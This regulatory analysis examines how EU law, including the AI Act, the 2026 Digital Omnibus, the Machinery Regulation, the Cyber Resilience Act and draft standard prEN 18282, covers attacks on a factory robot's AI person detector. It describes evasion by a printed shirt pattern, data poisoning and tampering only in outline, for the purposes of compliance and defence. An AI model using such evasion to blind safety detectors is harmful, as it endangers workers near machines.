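The list fits the attacks on our robot well, but it doesn't mention what the dishonest training company does when it tampers only with random numbers, which changes neither the data nor a pre-trained component. The list isn't exhaustive, though, and the general duty of resilience covers that tampering too. The clipboard fault might count as a model flaw even if nobody planted it.

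Article 15(5) doesn't set a level of resistance. It doesn't specify the size of pattern a system must withstand, the acceptable success rate for attacks, or what the attacker is assumed to know. A manufacturer could cite an image filter as its measure against evasion, even though an attacker who knows about the filter can get past it. That would be a poor argument given the duty of resilience, but a standard is needed to define how much resilience is enough.

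The Act also treats evasion as a cybersecurity problem. The preceding paragraph of the Act, on robustness, deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Any rule that treats the cybersecurity requirements as met therefore does the same for resistance to evasion.

### How machinery left the AI Act

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It left Article 15 unchanged but exempted machinery from it.

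Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts and toys, the Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the product law. For products in Section B, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the product law itself has to contain the AI requirements. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. Only the classification rule in Article 6(1), a rule on testing in real-world conditions, and the Act's closing articles still apply to a high-risk detector in a machine. Rules on regulatory sandboxes and related testing will also apply once machinery law contains the AI requirements.

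In return, the Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. The requirements must reflect Article 15 of the AI Act and the Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logging and human oversight. They must also reflect the Act's rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

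On 2 August 2028 the AI Act's own requirements start to apply to high-risk products in Section A. If the same person detector also watches the doorway of a lift and counts as high-risk there, Article 15 will apply to the lift on that date even if the Commission does nothing. The robot's version of Article 15 will exist only if the Commission has written it and neither the Parliament nor the Council has objected. If the Commission is late, the robot will have no AI-specific cybersecurity requirement, because Article 15 won't apply in the meantime.

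The AI Act lets a manufacturer keep selling a type and model that was on the market before the requirements applied, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. But the Omnibus doesn't give machinery a matching grace period for the new Annex III requirements, so any such period would have to come from the delegated acts.

### What applies to the robot, and when

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) also applies to the robot. It sets cybersecurity requirements for products that connect to a device or network, and doesn't exempt machinery. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

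| Date the manufacturer sells the robot | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act | AI-specific requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Applies, including points 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 | Reporting only | None, unless the delegated acts apply early |
| 1 March 2028 | Applies | Applies in full | None, unless the delegated acts apply early |
| 1 September 2028 | Applies | Applies in full | New parts of Annex III, if the detector is high-risk and the Commission has met its deadline |

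For more than 18 months, then, the manufacturer's main duty concerning attacks on the model may be the requirement in point 1.2.1 to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts. The AI Act's requirements for Section A products would not have covered this period, because the Omnibus also postponed them until August 2028.

The CRA's reporting duties may matter sooner. A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning after learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. The CRA defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. If someone wears a shirt with a printed pattern to get past robots at a customer's factory, the weakness in the detector plausibly fits. One could object that a shirt is not a cyber threat, but a careful manufacturer would report the incident anyway.

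From December 2027, the CRA will also require the manufacturer to protect the confidentiality of data stored on the robot. That should cover the weights file, which prEN 50742 would let a manufacturer leave readable.

### When the manufacturer needs a notified body

Under the Machinery Regulation, a notified body must always assess products in Part A of Annex I. Manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. They assess all other products themselves.

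| Product | Group | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a built-in frozen detector, if "self-evolving" excludes frozen models | Not listed | No |
| The same robot, if "self-evolving" includes frozen models | Part A | Always |
| Robot that adjusts its own detection threshold | Probably Part A | Always |
| Frozen detector sold separately as a device for detecting people, if "self-evolving" excludes it | Part B | Unless standards cover every relevant requirement |

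For a Part A product, the European Union's text lets the manufacturer choose between three procedures. The notified body can examine one design that every robot must then match, approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each machine individually. Individual checks suit a one-off production line better than a fleet. If the body has approved a single design, a retrained detector may need further approval from it. Approval of the quality system may therefore suit a manufacturer that retrains often.

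#### A loophole for frozen models

The meaning of "self-evolving" affects both the choice of assessor and whether the detector counts as high-risk. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a safety component is high-risk only if the product has to undergo third-party assessment. On the narrower reading, which fits the wording better, our robot with its frozen detector doesn't need that assessment. The detector is then not high-risk, so the delegated acts, which cover only high-risk systems, won't apply to it. Most person detectors on factory robots could fall outside the new requirements for this reason.

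The Commission could close this gap by adding a product category to Part A. It has the power to do so where a serious potential risk exists and, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or methods for assessing a new technology's risks are uncertain. A frozen model that determines whether a machine stops for people arguably meets both conditions. Naming that category explicitly would be better than interpreting "self-evolving" broadly enough to include it.

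The detector sold separately is a harder case. Its manufacturer needs a third-party assessment only if it doesn't apply the right standards, so it is debatable whether the product "has to" undergo one. The Omnibus lets makers of high-risk products in Section A keep any option to assess themselves by applying standards. That option would be pointless if using it stopped a product from being high-risk, which suggests that a product can be high-risk even if its maker has this option.

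#### Detectors that have no safety role

The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A system used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or performance doesn't qualify, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety does. This favors the design in which a laser scanner stops the robot and the camera network only plans routes, because the manufacturer can argue that the network isn't a safety component. That argument fails if the network can shrink the scanner's protective zone.

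#### The assessor's knowledge of AI

Under the AI Act, the assessment bodies that test high-risk systems apply for designation using a list of codes, one of which covers machine learning on images and video. Machinery has left this system, so the list's codes for product laws start at 0102. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to be competent for its tasks, but the body doesn't need the AI Act's image code. The manufacturer should therefore ask whether the body has designed an attack on a detector. A body that has only reviewed signatures and update procedures could check the integrity evidence properly and still not know which stopping trials to demand.

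### Certificates issued under the Cybersecurity Act

Under Article 20(9) of the Machinery Regulation, machinery is presumed to meet points 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity from an EU cybersecurity scheme. The scheme must come under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, and the EU must have published its reference in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only "insofar as those requirements are covered" by the certificate or statement. The move to Section B doesn't affect this rule, because the rule is part of machinery law.

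This is the most direct way for general cybersecurity evidence to count towards resistance to attacks on the model. The presumption covers point 1.2.1, which plausibly includes resistance to printed patterns. How far the presumption extends depends on what the certificate covers. The first EU scheme, EUCC, certifies products such as secure chips. It builds on Common Criteria, an international system in which a document called the security target lists the threats considered. If that list doesn't include printed patterns, the certificate gives no presumption about them.

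The certificate also has to cover the machinery itself. Article 20(9) applies to machinery "that have been certified", so a certificate for the chip that stores the robot's keys isn't enough. The presumption could also rest on a company's own assessment rather than a certificate, because the Cybersecurity Act allows a scheme to let manufacturers issue their own statements of conformity at the lowest assurance level.

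More schemes may follow. The Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act in January 2026 to speed up their development, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*. A scheme for industrial robots could be useful if it required attack tests on the detector, but would add little if it tested only network security.

Article 42(2) of the AI Act has nearly the same wording. A high-risk system with such a certificate or statement is presumed to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the document covers them. The lift manufacturer can use this rule, but the robot's manufacturer can't, because Articles 15 and 42 no longer apply to machinery.

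The delegated acts could accidentally widen the older machinery rule. Article 20(9) refers to points 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 by number, so if the Commission adds its requirements on poisoning and evasion to those points, a cybersecurity certificate could create a presumption of conformity with them, to the extent that it covers them. Putting the requirements in a new section of Annex III would be safer, because the presumption would not reach them and a certificate covering signed updates could not be mistaken for evidence about the detector.

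### The Cyber Resilience Act route

Article 12 of the CRA is more permissive. It deems a high-risk AI system to comply with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if three conditions are met. According to Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), the product must meet the CRA's essential requirements, and the manufacturer's processes must meet its requirements for handling vulnerabilities. The manufacturer's CRA declaration of conformity must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. The Omnibus repeats the rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act.

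The CRA's essential requirements resemble those for ordinary integrity evidence. They cover access control, encryption, protection of software and settings against manipulation, logging and security updates. If meeting these requirements were enough on its own, the law would accept evidence that nobody had changed the detector as evidence that it cannot be deceived.

Meeting the CRA's requirements probably isn't enough to show the protection that Article 15 demands, because the condition about the declaration would then add nothing. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), which explain the CRA's purpose, support this reading. They call for the manufacturer's risk assessment to consider AI-specific vulnerabilities, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. So a lift manufacturer that relies on Article 12 should have attack tests behind its declaration.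 But a recital has no binding force of its own, and a declaration is a short document that the manufacturer writes.

The Commission published guidance on the CRA on 27 July 2026. According to Jones Day, the guidance isn't binding. Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission may later issue guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act interact. It would help if that later guidance stated what a declaration must contain about attacks on models.

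#### Does Article 12 still help the robot's manufacturer?

A detector in the robot still fits the wording of Article 12, because Article 6 of the AI Act still classifies it as high-risk. But this now brings no benefit, because the law would deem the robot to comply with Article 15, which it no longer has to comply with.

Once the delegated acts copy Article 15 into Annex III, a manufacturer will have only a weak argument that a robot deemed to meet the original should also be deemed to meet the copy. The Omnibus's aim of consistent protection supports the argument, but Article 12 refers only to Article 15 of the AI Act, and Article 42 isn't among the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. Those acts can add requirements to Annex III but can't change the presumption rules in Article 20.

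According to the CRA's recitals, complying with the CRA could make it easier to comply with points 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate the overlap.

| Rule | Evidence accepted | Requirements it counts towards | Use to the robot's manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, Article 20(9) | Certificate or statement from an EU cybersecurity scheme | Points 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, as far as the document covers them | Available, once there is a suitable scheme |
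| AI Act, Article 42(2) | The same kind of document | Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the document covers them | None since July 2026 |
| CRA, Article 12, and AI Act, Article 42(3) | Compliance with the CRA, with a declaration that demonstrates Article 15's level of protection | Article 15's cybersecurity requirements | None since July 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation, Article 20(10) | Compliance with standards listed under the AI Act | Annex III's requirements for high-risk AI | Mainly once the delegated acts apply, if the detector is high-risk |

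### AI Act standards as a temporary substitute

The Omnibus added Article 20(10) so that manufacturers wouldn't have to wait for machinery standards on AI. A high-risk system that complies with the relevant standards listed under the AI Act is presumed to conform to Annex III's requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems".

It isn't clear what the presumption covers before the delegated acts apply, because Annex III doesn't yet have a set of requirements for high-risk AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the presumption as a bridge until the Commission adopts the delegated act. Under the legal text, however, it lasts until the EU lists machinery standards or adopts common specifications on AI, which could be well after August 2028. The presumption may therefore matter most after the delegated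 acts apply.

#### prEN 18282

The most relevant standard would be prEN 18282, a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems by a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It came out in May 2026, and DIN accepted comments until 15 July. As a draft, it gives no presumption of conformity. It would do so only if it became a European standard and the EU then listed it in the Official Journal.

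CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up AI standards by skipping the final vote when the enquiry result is positive. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. If prEN 18282 is handled this way, its first edition could contain errors that reviewers have already reported.

The draft follows Article 15(5) closely. It has separate sections on data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, each divided into measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the problem. Other sections cover tests for resistance to poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, events that trigger new tests, and acceptance criteria. These are the subjects missing from prEN 50742. The robot's manufacturer would need both standards, since prEN 18282 leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards.

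The draft defines an adversarial example too narrowly, as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical one. A printed shirt changes thousands of pixel values by a large amount, so a tester who followed this definition could try only faint changes to each pixel and miss attacks like the shirt. The draft's definition of model evasion would include the shirt, because it covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. The final text should use this broader idea throughout.

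The draft of prEN 18282 also defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss and the probability of an incident, whereas under the December 2025 draft of prEN 50742, the likelihood of being a target is irrelevant. A manufacturer that used one risk assessment for both standards could assume the printed shirt attack under prEN 50742 but dismiss it as improbable under prEN 18282. The manufacturer should assume the attack for both standards and estimate only how often it would succeed.

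prEN 18282 doesn't offer guarantees against all possible attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible for a field in which many defences fail, but it means that two compliant detectors may have very different resistance. The test results will tell a buyer more than a statement that the detector meets the standard.

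### The argument over the sectoral approach

The argument for moving machinery is that it avoids duplication. A robot with a high-risk detector would have come under two laws, each with its own documentation, risk management and assessment. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer have to assess the AI component under one regulation and the complete machine under another. The Omnibus also cites the specific nature of the machinery sector. This reason has some merit, because whether a missed detection injures someone depends on speed, braking distance and the laser scanner, which machinery engineers understand better than AI specialists do.

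Governments that explain the change stress that the duties remain. In Northern Ireland, for example, where the Machinery Regulation also applies, the Department for the Economy (2026) lists risk management, data governance, quality management and incident reporting among the obligations that the new machinery requirements must reflect. A memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly likewise describes the change as adding these requirements to Annex III.

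The duplication argument is weaker than it looks. The Omnibus's recitals state that the AI Act complements product laws without duplicating them, and they point to existing provisions that let a manufacturer include AI risks in its current risk and quality management. For products still in Section A, the Omnibus has a more limited remedy, which lets the Commission switch off individual AI Act requirements where the product law already gives equivalent protection. Lawmakers could have left machinery in Section A and used the same remedy, and Article 15 would have remained as a fallback if the Commission acted late.

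Trade unions have particular reason for concern. The European Trade Union Confederation had already opposed delaying compulsory third-party assessment, which now matters more because it decides whether the new AI requirements apply at all. Workers also lose a right under the AI Act, which requires employers to inform them and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. That duty no longer applies to our robot, and the delegated acts don't have to reflect it. Machinery law mainly binds manufacturers and suppliers, so national employment law would have to impose the duty instead.

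EUROGIP takes a middle position. It regards the change as a reorganisation of the duties, but notes that its effectiveness depends on what the delegated acts contain. That seems right, because a requirement for "appropriate cybersecurity measures" would technically reflect Article 15 but let the manufacturer rely on its signatures and logs. The delegated acts should name poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks, and require test evidence for each attack that could affect safety.

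### Regulators that ask about attacks directly

Medical device and aviation regulators have proposed asking for evidence about attacks on models, in addition to ordinary cybersecurity evidence.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It describes how attackers might poison training data, steal a model or infer details about it, craft inputs that deceive it, or access sensitive data. They might also bias a model or degrade its performance over time. The FDA recommends that manufacturers address these threats in the cybersecurity part of their application to sell a device. For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans would explain how someone could alter a scan to hide a tumour, and what prevents this.

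The guidance makes recommendations but sets no pass marks. A manufacturer should check whether a final version has replaced the draft. The guidance improves on the EU's presumption rules because a reviewer sees the ordinary security evidence and the evidence about the model together. A manufacturer that supplies a list of software components and a plan for security updates still needs the section on altered scans.

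The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that an applicant should identify the security risks specific to machine learning that could affect safety, document how it will reduce them, and then verify that its measures work. The verification step matters most here because an applicant that used an image filter against adversarial patterns would have to attack the filter to show that it works. In November 2025, EASA followed the paper with a formal proposal for specifications on AI trustworthiness.

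The Omnibus is looser on aviation than on machinery. When the Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's requirements "into account". For machinery, it must ensure that they "are reflected", with a consistent level of protection and a fixed date. Aviation still has the stronger practical safeguard, because an authority normally approves an aircraft design before the aircraft flies. A notified body could ask the robot's manufacturer for EASA's three kinds of evidence under point 1.2.1. But if the frozen detector needs no notified body, the manufacturer can sign its own declaration of conformity even if no one else has asked how the robot responds to a printed shirt.
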